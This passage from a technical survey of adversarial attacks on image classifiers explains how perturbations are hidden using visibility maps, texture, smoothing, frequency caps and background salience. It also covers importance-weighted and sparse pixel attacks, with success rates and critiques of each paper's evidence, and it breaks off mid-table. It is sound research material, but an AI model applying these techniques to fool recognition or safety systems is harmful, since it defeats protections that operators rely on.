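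The search is greedy. In each round, it changes the 20 highest-ranked pixels by 0.01, about two and a half 8-bit steps, then recomputes the gradient and the ranking. It stops when D reaches the limit or, in the visibility tests, as soon as the attack succeeds. The search does not have to use every pixel. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, it would need at least 40 rounds to do so, and it can choose the same pixels repeatedly. This puts the method between a weighted whole-image attack and a sparse one. (Other attacks use similar maps to choose a small support, as described in "Can changes to a few pixels or one region be hidden?")

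Luo and colleagues measured D for successful attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack averaged 44.78 on one dataset and 51.98 on the other. An iterated FGSM averaged 65.23 and 78.23, and JSMA, which changes a few pixels by the maximum amount, averaged 80.34 and 92.25. (The paper is inconsistent about which number in each pair belongs to MNIST.) These results are weak evidence about visibility, because their attack was designed to keep D low. As evidence from human vision, they gave eight example images but did not test observers. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) nevertheless adopted the same formula as a general measure of visibility in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, calling it Perturbation Sensitivity Distance.

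Quan and colleagues replaced the continuous map with three classes of pixel. They first apply a filter that responds wherever brightness varies along some direction. A pixel with a weak response counts as smooth. If the response is strong, the pixel counts as texture when many of its neighbours also respond strongly, and as an edge when few do. Each class has its own penalty M, and the total cost is

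(M₁δ₁)² + (M₂δ₂)² + … + (Mₙδₙ)²

This is the weighted sum of squares from the previous section, with wᵢ = Mᵢ², so it favors small changes to every pixel, unlike the proportional penalty of Luo and colleagues.

To show how much placement matters, Quan and colleagues added two kinds of noise to copies of one photograph. Both had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 19.46 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 27 steps per value. PSNR depends only on the mean squared change, and a higher figure means less change. Noise spread at random made the picture visibly grainy, but they judged that noise placed according to local structure was not noticeable.

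They tested the penalty in targeted black-box attacks on the network ResNet-50, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. Such attacks begin with a large perturbation and shrink it with each query, so a lot of noise remains when queries are limited. The table gives results after 12,000 queries for two search algorithms, SignOPT and HSJA. SSIM measures how similar two images are in local structure, and identical images score 1.

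| Search and cost | SSIM | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| SignOPT, weighted cost | 0.83 | 29.55 |
| SignOPT, plain L2 | 0.66 | 29.31 |
| HSJA, weighted cost | 0.80 | 25.07 |
| HSJA, plain L2 | 0.55 | 26.99 |

With HSJA, the weighted attack produced roughly 50% more squared error than the plain one but scored much higher for structure. This is the intended effect of a visibility map, which allows more total change in order to reduce change where it is easy to see.

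A penalty can also measure colour difference. Equal steps in red, green and blue do not look equally large, so the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defines measures of colour difference, written ΔE, that are meant to match perception. In the simplest version, ΔE is the ordinary distance between two colours in a space with one axis for lightness and two for hue and saturation. *DASH* (2025) describes the attack PerC-AL, which adds up ΔE over all pixels and includes the total in the quantity it minimises. This lets the attack make larger numerical changes in colours where people see less difference. But ΔE compares each pixel only with its original, regardless of the texture around it, so the same colour shift adds as much to the penalty in the sky as in a hedge.

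Texture weighting is also used against models other than classifiers. Zhang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation*, protect photographs of faces with changes that make face-editing models produce visibly damaged results. They find texture with local binary patterns, which compare each pixel with its eight neighbours and record a 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for the rest. These patterns don't record the size of the differences, so a filter first removes faint noise from flat areas. The method then combines the texture features with an importance map from an image-recognition network.

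On the face collection CelebA-HQ, the protected images had a PSNR of 39.9 decibels, compared with 35.8 to 38.8 for four earlier methods. The method disrupted an average of 81.8% of edits across five face-editing models, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method. The comparison does not isolate the effect of texture, because the importance map and the training objective also differed. An importance map alone has a different purpose, as Shirian and Vadaei state that theirs redistributes a fixed budget and does not optimise perceptual similarity.

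### Smoothing that follows the picture

A map of weights controls how much each pixel changes, but not how the changes to neighbouring pixels combine. Few people will notice if every pixel of a clear sky becomes two steps brighter, but the sky looks grainy if a random half of the pixels become two steps brighter and the rest two steps darker. Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, so neither a pixelwise map nor any of the four norms distinguishes them.

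Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with Laplacian smoothing. They link nearby pixels and give each link a weight wᵢⱼ, which is high if the two pixels have similar colours in the original image. For a raw perturbation z, the smoothed perturbation r is the one that minimises

(α/2) · Σ wᵢⱼ(r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ)² + (1 − α) · Σ (rᵢ − zᵢ)²

where r̂ᵢ is rᵢ divided by the square root of the total weight of pixel i's links. The first sum penalises different changes to linked pixels, and the second keeps r close to z. At α = 0 there is no smoothing, and the effect strengthens as α approaches 1. A final rescaling ensures that the smoothing leaves an even change as it is.

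Suppose two identical neighbouring pixels are linked only to each other, with weight 1 and α = 0.95. Raw changes of +4 and −4 become +0.10 and −0.10, so the grain almost disappears. Raw changes of +4 and +2 become +3.03 and +2.97, so the shared brightening remains. Across a sharp edge, the weight is close to 0, so the two sides can change independently. The perturbation is therefore smooth in the sky, can be noisy in foliage and may jump at the outline of a roof.

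Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of building this into an attack. The simpler way was to smooth each gradient in an L2 version of PGD before taking the step. They also modified Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small successful perturbation by minimising its squared L2 norm together with a classification loss. The modified attack still adjusts z freely, but it computes the norm and the loss from the smoothed version r. The table shows success rates and mean L2 distances for successful attacks on a small MNIST network and two ImageNet networks.

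| Attack | MNIST | Inception-v3 | ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 2.49 | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| Carlini and Wagner, smoothed | 100%, 1.97 | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |
| PGD | 100%, 1.71 | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
| PGD, smoothed | 97%, 3.36 | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that smoothing made the Carlini and Wagner perturbations smaller, since they expected the extra constraint to make them larger. An exact search over all perturbations can never do worse than a search over only smooth ones, so the original attack must have stopped short of the best solution. Plain PGD's result on Inception-v3 confirms this, with a distance of 1.80 compared with 4.91 for the original attack. The table therefore shows that smooth perturbations can succeed almost every time, but not that smoothness makes attacks more efficient.

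Smoothing lowered success rates more against an Inception-v3 that its developers had trained on attacked images, from 95% to 75% for the Carlini and Wagner attack and from 100% to 69% for PGD. As evidence that the smoothed perturbation is invisible, Zhang and colleagues used a filter that exaggerates local variation. On an example photograph, the filter revealed the patterns left by five earlier attacks but not the smoothed perturbation.

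### Fine and coarse patterns

Some methods use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to limit the perturbation by spatial frequency. Any 8 × 8 block of an image is a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. The DCT computes how much of each pattern the block contains, and an inverse transform turns these 64 amounts back into pixel values.

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, gave each of the 64 frequency bands its own cap. They started from a just-noticeable-difference (JND) threshold for each band, calculated with a model of contrast sensitivity based on frequency, display brightness and viewing distance (for instance, 60 centimetres). They then multiplied each threshold by a factor that rises smoothly with frequency between two constants, because they had found that letting high frequencies exceed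 the threshold made the attack more effective without making it much more visible.

Deng and Karam's attack is universal, meaning that a single perturbation must work on many images. A neural network turns a fixed random pattern into 64 values for each block and colour channel, all between −1 and 1. The program scales these to the caps, converts them to pixel changes and adds them to a batch of training images. It then uses the classifier's loss on that batch to update the network. Deng and Karam attacked 24 classifiers, made by training four models on each of six collections of textures and materials. Their attack changed the predicted class more often than earlier universal attacks capped at 10/255 per coordinate on four of the collections, and about as often on the other two.

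A universal perturbation can exploit the eye's low sensitivity to fine detail, but it can't use contrast masking, because the attacker does not know where the next image will be flat. Attacks on a single image can use both. *DASH* describes SSAH, which splits the image into coarse and fine parts with a wavelet transform and penalises changes to the coarse part. Another attack, AdvDrop, removes fine components that people cannot perceive instead of adding new ones.

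These methods and Laplacian smoothing produce opposite changes in a clear sky. SSAH discourages coarse changes everywhere, so it leaves fine noise there, whereas smoothing removes the fine noise and leaves a gradual shift in brightness. Either can be hard to see if it is small enough. A viewer without the original for comparison may miss a gradual shift, while one looking from a distance may miss fine noise.

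Small shifts in the image also disrupt fine patterns more than coarse ones. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested perturbations meant to protect photographs from face recognition, using 300 faces and an average change of 16/255. When the perturbation covered the whole frame, shifting the image by half a pixel reduced the protection by 31.2 points for fine changes and 0.4 points for coarse ones. An attacker who chooses fine changes because the eye is less sensitive to their contrast may therefore produce a perturbation that works only if the image reaches the model unaltered.

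### Larger changes in the background

People look at some parts of a picture more than others. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses this in its dual-perturbation attack, which allows larger changes in the background than in the foreground. In one version, the cap is 4/255 on the foreground and 20/255 on the background. This is a weighted whole-image attack whose map has only two values. The aim was to avoid suspicion, so background changes could be visible as long as they did not attract attention.

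Tong and colleagues separated foreground from background in two ways. One uses a segmentation model, which labels the pixels belonging to each object. The other uses DeepGaze II, which predicts where people will look. It assigns each pixel a share of attention, and the shares add up to 1. Pixels above the midpoint between the lowest and highest share count as foreground.

Strong noise could itself draw the eye to the background. To discourage this, the attacker maximises

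L(x + δ, y) + λ · S(x + δ)

where L is the classification loss and S is the total share of attention that DeepGaze II assigns to the foreground after the change. A larger λ puts more emphasis on keeping attention there. The algorithm is a modified PGD. It starts from random changes within both limits and computes the gradient of the whole expression. It then takes a separate step in each region, returns each part to its own limit, adds the two parts together and repeats.

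The main tests used ImageNet photographs from ten classes, with an L2 limit of 2 on the foreground and 20 on the background. The foreground usually covered 50% to 60% of the image and, in most cases, kept more than 90% of the predicted attention. Moderate increases in λ raised this share without making the attack much less effective. But the same kind of model defined the foreground, guided the attack and measured the result, so these tests do not show that people would find the images unsuspicious.

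DeepGaze II's attention map predicts where people look, while a JND map predicts which changes they can see when they look there. The dual-perturbation attack allows five times as much change in the sky behind an aeroplane as on the aeroplane itself, because the sky is background, but contrast masking hides almost none of the change there. A busy pattern on the aeroplane would hide more noise, even though its limit is lower. An attacker could respect both maps by using the smaller of the two limits at each pixel, but this would weaken the attack.

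Tong and colleagues also tested a defence they called AT-Dual, which is adversarial training on images produced by the dual-perturbation attack without its salience term. Training requires dividing each image into foreground and background, but the finished model classifies images without segmenting them, so an attacker can't defeat it by fooling the segmentation step.

For comparison, they trained a model against ordinary PGD with an L2 limit of 2. Under the dual-perturbation attack with limits of 2 and 20, its accuracy fell below 10%, while AT-Dual was up to 40 percentage points more accurate. This is unsurprising, since the attack could move an image about ten times as far as anything in the ordinary model's training. More informatively, AT-Dual was also up to 20 points more accurate against ordinary PGD once the limit exceeded 3, and it lost little accuracy on unaltered images. Its gradients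 suggest that it relied less on the background. The ImageNet test set contained only 100 images, so small differences between the models mean little.

Randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, did not help much. On a set of small images from six classes, one version's accuracy fell from 61.7% without an attack to 13.7% with caps of 4/255 and 20/255, and to 1.9% when both caps doubled.

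The unequal caps also complicate comparisons with uniform attacks. If half of the image is foreground, caps of 4/255 and 20/255 average 12/255, so the fair uniform cap is 12/255. A uniform cap of 4/255 would permit only a third as much total change.

### Caps, penalties and filters in flat regions

An attacker can use the same visibility map to cap the change at each pixel, to penalize the total change, or to filter the perturbation. The choice may make little difference in a photograph full of leaves and gravel, but it matters much more for skies, cartoons and scanned documents, where most pixels have almost no texture to hide a change. In the table, wᵢ is high where people notice changes easily.

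| Use of the map | Rule | What happens in a flat region |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | \|δᵢ\| ≤ ε/wᵢ | Changes stay small, even if the attack then fails |
| Penalty | Maximise the loss minus λ · Σ wᵢδᵢ² | Changes can grow if they raise the loss enough |
| Filter | Replace δ with a masked or smoothed version | Noise disappears, along with part of the attack's effect |

Capping the change at each pixel gives the firmest guarantee. Suppose a map allows one step of change at a flat pixel and 20 steps at a textured one. The average cap is 10.5 steps in a photograph that is half textured, but 1.95 steps in a cartoon with 5% texture. If all gradient entries are the same size, the attacker can influence the model less than a fifth as much through the cartoon as through the photograph. Multiplying every cap in the cartoon by about 5.4 would make up the difference, but it would allow changes of 108 steps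 at textured pixels and more than five at flat ones. If the map assigns a flat pixel less than one step, an image stored with 8 bits per value cannot change there at all.

A single cap for the whole image avoids this problem, but it ignores the map and can control visibility poorly. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) perturbed images so that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, would fail to report an object in a chosen region. With a cap of 0.2, or 51/255, the model BLIP2-T5 still detected the object in 12.2% of images, and the average SSIM was 0.80. Without any cap, detection fell to 6.1% and SSIM rose to 0.89. With a cap of 20/255, SSIM was 0.94 but detection was 30.8%. The noise was most visible in flat areas, and the researchers concluded that the right limit depends on the region.

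A penalty allows a visible change when it helps the attack enough. If a flat pixel has 50 times the weight of a textured one but also 50 times the gradient, the squared penalty leads to equal changes at both. The attack succeeds more easily than with strict caps, but some of its changes may be obvious. In a completely flat image, all the weights are equal and the penalty becomes an ordinary L2 penalty, so the map no longer helps hide the changes. Penalties can also apply within a region. *IAP* (2025) uses one based on visibility in a patch attack, where raising its weight made the patch harder to see but slightly reduced success.

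A mask filters a perturbation by deleting changes in flat areas or scaling them down. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a JND map this way to attack models that rate image quality. It averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and over several source models, takes the sign, and then removes the changes that the mask marks as unsuitable. Because the mask is applied last, it has the same weakness as caps applied to a finished perturbation.

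Laplacian smoothing still permits changes in flat areas, but only broad, even ones, which may do little to fool the model. On MNIST, with its large areas of pure black and white, Zhang and colleagues found that the smoothed gradient had little in common with the original gradient, and the mean distance for PGD nearly doubled. In the worst ImageNet example, a picture with flat stripes, the distance rose from 2.77 to 31.76. With the smoothed version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the distance on the same picture was only 10.32, probably because that attack takes the smoothing into account while searching.

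Flat images might also need less change. *OTI* (2026) reports that images with weak texture and low contrast tend to be easier to attack, as do images with a small main object. For example, murky underwater photographs of sturgeon were generally easier to attack than clear ones taken above the water. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite with their weighted distance, which was higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. They attributed this partly to the digits' uniform backgrounds and partly to the MNIST model's greater accuracy. The two findings are compatible if a flat image needs a smaller perturbation but each unit of change is easier to see.

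## What happens when the weights follow the model's sensitivity instead?

An attacker can use an importance map of the classifier's sensitivity to concentrate a limited perturbation on the pixels where it does the most damage. When Shirian and Vadaei weighted attacks this way, success rates rose on all ten models they tested, but the altered images became less similar to the originals. An importance map is more likely to help hide a perturbation if the attacker uses it to make a smaller change overall.

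### Building the map from a gradient

Shirian and Vadaei start with the gradient of the correct class's score, which they compute once, on the unaltered image. They turn it into one weight M for each pixel in four steps:

1. Average the absolute gradient over the three colour channels.
2. Reduce any value above the 99.5th percentile to that percentile, so that a few isolated spikes don't dominate the map.
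3. Divide by the mean.
4. Keep every weight between 0.05 and 8, and rescale the map so that its mean is 1.

For example, if four pixels have averaged gradients of 8, 4, 2 and 2, the mean is 4, and dividing by it gives weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. These weights then stay fixed for the whole attack, although the true gradient changes as the image does.

### Masks, caps and preferences

An attacker can use such a map as a mask, which forbids any change outside the important area. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Saliency Attack* in a black-box setting, where they could not compute gradients. They noticed that the brightest pixels in a gradient map roughly mark the main object, so they used a separate model that finds this object from the picture alone. Their attack tries changes on 16 × 16 blocks within the object, picks the block with the most effect and splits it into smaller blocks,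 so the final perturbation can be much smaller than the mask.

The sensitivity map can also set the limit on how much each pixel may change, with larger changes allowed at important pixels. This makes results harder to interpret, because a higher success rate may come from the larger limits rather than from the map. A soft preference avoids this problem because it rewards changes to important pixels without altering the limits.

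### A reward within fixed limits

Shirian and Vadaei use a soft preference. Every attack in their main comparison must keep pixel values valid and satisfy

|δᵢ| ≤ Eᵢ and (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_D|)/D ≤ b

where D is the number of coordinates, Eᵢ is the cap on coordinate i, and b is 4/255. The caps vary at random around 12/255, with a standard deviation of 2/255, and have no connection with importance. The budget is large. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph it adds up to about 2,361, or 39 times the L1 budget of 60 that the same paper uses for conventional attacks on ImageNet. With such low caps, an attacker has to change more than a quarter of the coordinates to use it all, so this is a whole-image attack and not a sparse one.

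The attack maximises the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the reward

R = (1/(D · b)) · Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

The program replaces |δᵢ| with a smooth approximation. It rewards changes at pixels of above-average importance and penalizes changes at pixels of below-average importance. In the four-pixel example, changing every pixel by 4 gives a sum of 0, while changes of 8, 4, 2 and 2 give 8 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 6.

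Subtracting 1 from each weight, known as centring, makes the reward push changes further from zero at important pixels and back towards zero elsewhere. If the total change is fixed, centring doesn't affect which perturbations the reward favours, because the sums with M and with M − 1 differ only by a constant. It does affect the search, which uses only the sign of each entry in the objective's gradient, apart from some momentum carried over from earlier steps. An uncentred reward pushes every change further from zero, whatever the pixel's weight, so it barely redistributes the changes. It can also stop a change from reversing direction when the loss gradient favours a reversal.

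Shirian and Vadaei tested ten models trained to resist attacks. They compared the method with three attacks adapted to the same budget and caps: two forms of APGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and PMA, which uses the gap between class probabilities. Each had 50 steps. The table averages the results for each dataset. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Models | Success, best baseline | Success with reward | Share of change in the most important 10% of pixels |
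|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 13.4% | 20.3% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 28.2% | 33.8% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 31.6% | 44.5% | 20.3% |

The new attack beat the best baseline on every model, by margins from 2.52 percentage points on a CIFAR-100 model to 17.70 on an ImageNet model. For the baselines, the share in the last column would be about 11%, almost the same as an even spread. The new attack did not use more of the budget, since its average change per coordinate was 3.91 to 3.97 steps of 1/255, compared with about 4 for the baselines.

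### Even a random map helps

To find out how much of the gain came from the map itself, Shirian and Vadaei altered the map and repeated the attack on one model per dataset.

| Map used in the reward | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-100 success | ImageNet success | Share in top 10% of pixels, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| True map, uncentred | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 10.3% |
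| Randomly shuffled map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.7% |
| Reversed map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| True map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 29.1% |

A shuffled map has no information about which pixels matter, yet it produced between 31% and 43% of the full gain. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even rewarding changes to the least important pixels was better than no reward. This is probably because the equal steps of a sign-based search don't suit an L1 budget, so any reward that makes the changes uneven can help. The true map helps further by choosing better pixels. The smoothed map did nearly as well as the true one, so the method doesn't depend on picking out single pixels.

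Favoring important pixels too strongly makes the attack succeed less often. On CIFAR-10, the success rate peaked at 20.6% with λ = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ = 1, even though the share of change at important pixels kept rising.

The results also don't show that this is the best way to use an L1 budget, as Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge. They separately adapted APGD-L1 to the same budget and caps, and it succeeded on 32.6% of images against 18.0% for their method on a CIFAR-10 model, 49.2% against 32.5% on a CIFAR-100 model, and 69.0% against 36.0% on an ImageNet model. APGD-L1 picks the coordinates with the largest gradient entries at every step, which in effect gives it an up-to-date importance map without a separate one.

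### Larger caps where the model is sensitive

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method*, use the sensitivity map to set caps. Their method, SD-SGSM, covers one part of the image at a time with a blank square and measures how much the class scores change. It then gives the most sensitive area a larger cap than the rest. SD-SGSM also replaces the sign of each gradient entry g with tanh(ω · g), which varies smoothly between −1 and 1. With ω = 5, entries of 0.05 and 0.2 become about 0.24 and 0.76, whereas the sign function turns both into 1.

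The table separates the two changes in a one-step attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, starting from FGSM with a cap of 8/255.

| Attack | Success | L2 norm | Largest change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.6% | 1.724 | 8/255 | 0.923 |
| With smoothing | 82.1% | 1.432 | 8/255 | 0.943 |
| With larger caps in the sensitive area | 83.6% | 1.752 | 14/255 | 0.921 |
| With both | 83.2% | 1.466 | 14/255 | 0.941 |

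The larger caps added one percentage point of success and made the image slightly less similar to the original. All the improvement in similarity came from smoothing. Xu and colleagues state that no change exceeds 8/255, but the measured maximum is 14/255. The norms are consistent with changes of 14/255 in a single 4 × 4 square and 8/255 everywhere else. The extra percentage point may therefore come just from allowing larger changes.

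In a ten-step test, SD-SGSM succeeded on 99.4% of images with an SSIM of 0.983, while PGD succeeded on 100% with an SSIM of 0.955. But PGD had a cap of 8/255, and both of SD-SGSM's caps were 4/255. Because SD-SGSM's two caps were equal, the map apparently had no effect in this comparison, and the smaller cap alone could explain the higher SSIM. FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, did better than SD-SGSM on both measures, with 99.9% success and an SSIM of 0.999.

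### Superpixels in a black-box attack

*SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels, and weights each group as a whole. To measure their importance, it hides random sets of superpixels and records the classifier's confidence each time. A superpixel is important if confidence tends to be high when it is visible.

The untargeted attack divides an L1 budget of 20 among the superpixels in proportion to their importance and changes every pixel in a superpixel by the same amount. A superpixel with 10% of the total importance would receive 2. If it had 500 pixels, each would change by 0.004, or about one 8-bit step. The attack works through the superpixels in small batches, most important first, and stops when the classifier makes a mistake. If it hasn't succeeded after the last batch, it applies stronger changes to the most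 important 5%.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, SPARC made the network Inception-v3 fail 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 queries, including those needed for the map. Dai and colleagues' attack succeeded 87.5% of the time in the same comparison. The table compares SPARC with two attacks that don't use superpixels.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Queries | L2 norm | Targeted success | Queries | L2 norm |
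|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 2.62 | 65.7% | 1,614 | 0.48 |
| EigenBA | 98.6% | 383 | 3.62 | 80.6% | 2,730 | 7.93 |
| BABIES-DCT | 87.9% | 1,907 | 5.00 | 99.2% | 9,429 | 12.00 |

The targeted version instead builds candidate changes from the differences between the original image and photographs of the chosen class. Its average L2 norm is very small, but its success rate is also much lower. If the average covers only successful attacks, it leaves out the third of images on which the attack failed, and those would probably have needed larger changes. Ho and colleagues did not test the same superpixels with equal weights, so how much the importance map contributes is unknown.

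Changing all the pixels in a superpixel by the same amount should leave less grain than changing each one independently, for the same reason that Laplacian smoothing does. Any sudden jumps in the perturbation fall on the borders between superpixels, which often follow edges already in the picture.

### Choosing a norm for each coordinate

An attacker can also use the search to find which coordinates to change most. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) uses the same gradient to calculate the best step under each of three limits: L1, which gives the most concentrated step, L2, and L-infinity, which gives the most even. For each coordinate, the attack learns which of the three steps raises the loss most when combined with the choices made for the other coordinates.

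On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist all three kinds of attack, this succeeded on 69% of the images that the model had classified correctly. AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, succeeded on 47% with an L-infinity limit and 41% with an L1 limit. But against a model trained to resist only L-infinity attacks, AutoAttack with an L1 limit did better, at 88% compared with 78%.

Tran and colleagues group the coordinates by the norm chosen for them and give each group the full budget for that norm (12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 0.03 for L-infinity). The combined perturbation as a whole can exceed all three limits, so the comparison does not use equal budgets, and some of the higher success may come from the larger set of permitted changes.

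### Does importance weighting make the change harder to see?

These papers differ greatly in how they support their claims about visibility. The table lists their evidence and the evidence from *CAMERAS* (2021), a paper on importance maps, which confines PGD to the most important pixels. MAD (most apparent distortion) is a formula meant to predict how strong a distortion looks to people. LPIPS and DISTS compare images using features extracted by a neural network.

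| Work | Use of importance | Evidence about visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Shirian and Vadaei | Reward | Worse than baselines on LPIPS, DISTS and SSIM |
| Xu and colleagues | Larger caps | SSIM slightly worse from the caps alone |
| Tran and colleagues | Learned choice of norm | On CIFAR-10, better PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than AutoAttack with L1 or L-infinity limits, worse than with L2 |
| Dai and colleagues | Mask on the main object | Better MAD than other black-box attacks |
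| *CAMERAS* | Mask on important pixels | An example figure with a cap of 12/255 |
| Ho and colleagues | Division of the budget | L2 norm and example pictures only |

Shirian and Vadaei provide the clearest comparison, because all their attacks had the same budget. On ImageNet, the reward raised average LPIPS from about 0.042 for the baselines to 0.051 and lowered SSIM from about 0.95 to 0.937. The largest change to any coordinate averaged 17/255, compared with 12/255 to 14/255 for the baselines. The pattern was the same when they compared only images on which both attacks succeeded.

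Masks probably gave better results because they reduce the total change. If a mask limits the perturbation to a fifth of the picture and the per-pixel cap stays the same, the total can fall by up to four-fifths. *CAMERAS* reports that PGD fooled the classifier just as often with its mask, which would mean that most of the original perturbation was unnecessary. Shirian and Vadaei's attack moves the change from unimportant pixels to important ones, so the total hardly falls and the changes to important pixels grow. They did not run a direct test, which would reduce the weighted attack's budget until it succeeded only as often as the unweighted one and then compare the images.

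### When people look at the same pixels

Importance maps can also make an attack easier to notice, because the pixels that matter most to the model may lie on the object people are looking at. Tong and colleagues, whose attack allows larger changes in the background, give the example of a photograph of bears. Changes of up to 40/255 in the background left the bears easy to recognise, while changes of the same size to the bears made them more ambiguous. An importance map could put the larger changes on the bears instead of the background.

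How often this conflict arises depends on the model. In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues attacked 283 ImageNet models and compared where the changes fell with maps of the parts of each picture that people had marked as helping them recognise the object. They used PGD with an L2 limit. Each step of this attack is proportional to the gradient, so the perturbation should resemble a map of each pixel's importance to the model. They compared the two maps by rank correlation, where 1 would mean that the largest changes fell exactly on the parts people found most useful.

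More accurate models generally had lower correlations. The correlation was 0.38 for MixNet-L, which classified 79% of images correctly, and −0.15 for the most accurate model, which classified 90% correctly. For the more accurate models, an importance map may place changes in the surroundings, where people might see them but dismiss them as ordinary image noise. Linsley and colleagues did not test whether people noticed the changes, and the part of an image that helps with recognition is not always the part that attracts attention.

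Models trained to resist attacks had moderate correlations, which makes the conflict more likely. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that these models' gradients follow features that people recognise, while the gradients of ordinary models look much noisier. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that such claims rest mostly on looking at pictures of what the models have learned rather than on experiments with people. All ten of Shirian and Vadaei's models were trained to resist attacks, so their reward may have moved the changes onto the main object as well as enlarging them.

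Linsley and colleagues also trained models to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. Successful attacks on these models matched the human maps better than attacks on any other model tested. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture almost untouched. Few pixels outside the areas that people use to recognise the object would matter to such a model, so an attacker would need texture within those areas to hide the perturbation.

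## How do sparse attacks find the few pixels that matter?

A sparse attacker has to choose at most k pixels to change and a new colour for each one.

Trying every option is impossible even for a tiny image. A 32 × 32 picture has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of them. Running the classifier once for each set would take about ten million years at a billion images per second. The attack must also choose a colour for each pixel. If every colour channel could only be 0 or 1, there would be eight colours per pixel and about 3.6 × 10³² options in total. With all 16.8 million 8-bit colours, there would be about 6 × 10⁹⁵ options.

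Attackers therefore use approximate searches. Some use the gradient to choose pixels, some ignore it and test changes by trial and error, and the best recent attack combines the two methods.

### Early methods

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced, ranks the coordinates by how well they serve a targeted attack. For each coordinate i, let aᵢ be the derivative of the target class's score and bᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. The saliency of the coordinate is

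S(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and otherwise 0

A coordinate with a = 0.5 and b = −0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. One with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 has a saliency of 0, because raising it would also increase the other classes' combined score. In each iteration, JSMA computes the derivatives, changes the coordinate with the highest saliency by a fixed amount and checks the classifier's answer. A mirrored formula finds coordinates to lower instead of raise. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), JSMA succeeded 97% of the time while changing 4.02% of the input, or about 32 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, but it was very slow.

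Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, did without gradients. They used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. For a one-pixel attack, a candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour. The program starts with 400 random candidates and produces 400 children in each round. Each child combines three randomly chosen candidates a, b and c:

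child = a + 0.5 · (b − c)

The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets but calls this the usual formula, which has a minus sign. Suppose a is (10, 12, 200, 30, 40), b is (20, 8, 255, 100, 0) and c is (16, 10, 155, 60, 80). The child is then (12, 11, 250, 50, 0), a bright red pixel close to a's position. The child replaces its parent if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries.

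On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, changing one pixel fooled three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of images. On ImageNet, it fooled the early network AlexNet on 16.0% of images. Su and colleagues also reported rates of 64% to 73%, but those came from a version of CIFAR-10 that included rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged images.

### SparseFool's flat boundary

SparseFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat, as described in "How does an attacker divide a limited budget among pixels?". To find this surface, Modas and colleagues first run DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest L2 route to another class. The point where DeepFool crosses the boundary fixes the surface's position, and the difference between the gradients of the two classes' scores at that point gives its direction, w.

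Suppose w = (4, 3, 2, 1), and the weighted sum of the changes has to reach 2.4 for the image to touch the surface. SparseFool starts with the first coordinate, which would have to change by 2.4/4 = 0.6. If it can change by only 0.5, it contributes 2.0, and the second coordinate changes by 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13 to supply the remaining 0.4. SparseFool then checks the classifier's output and repeats the process if necessary. In practice, it aims somewhat beyond the boundary, which makes success more likely but changes more pixels.

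Modas and colleagues compared the three methods on the network ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, giving the one-pixel attack as many pixels as it needed.

| Attack | Success | Median share of pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
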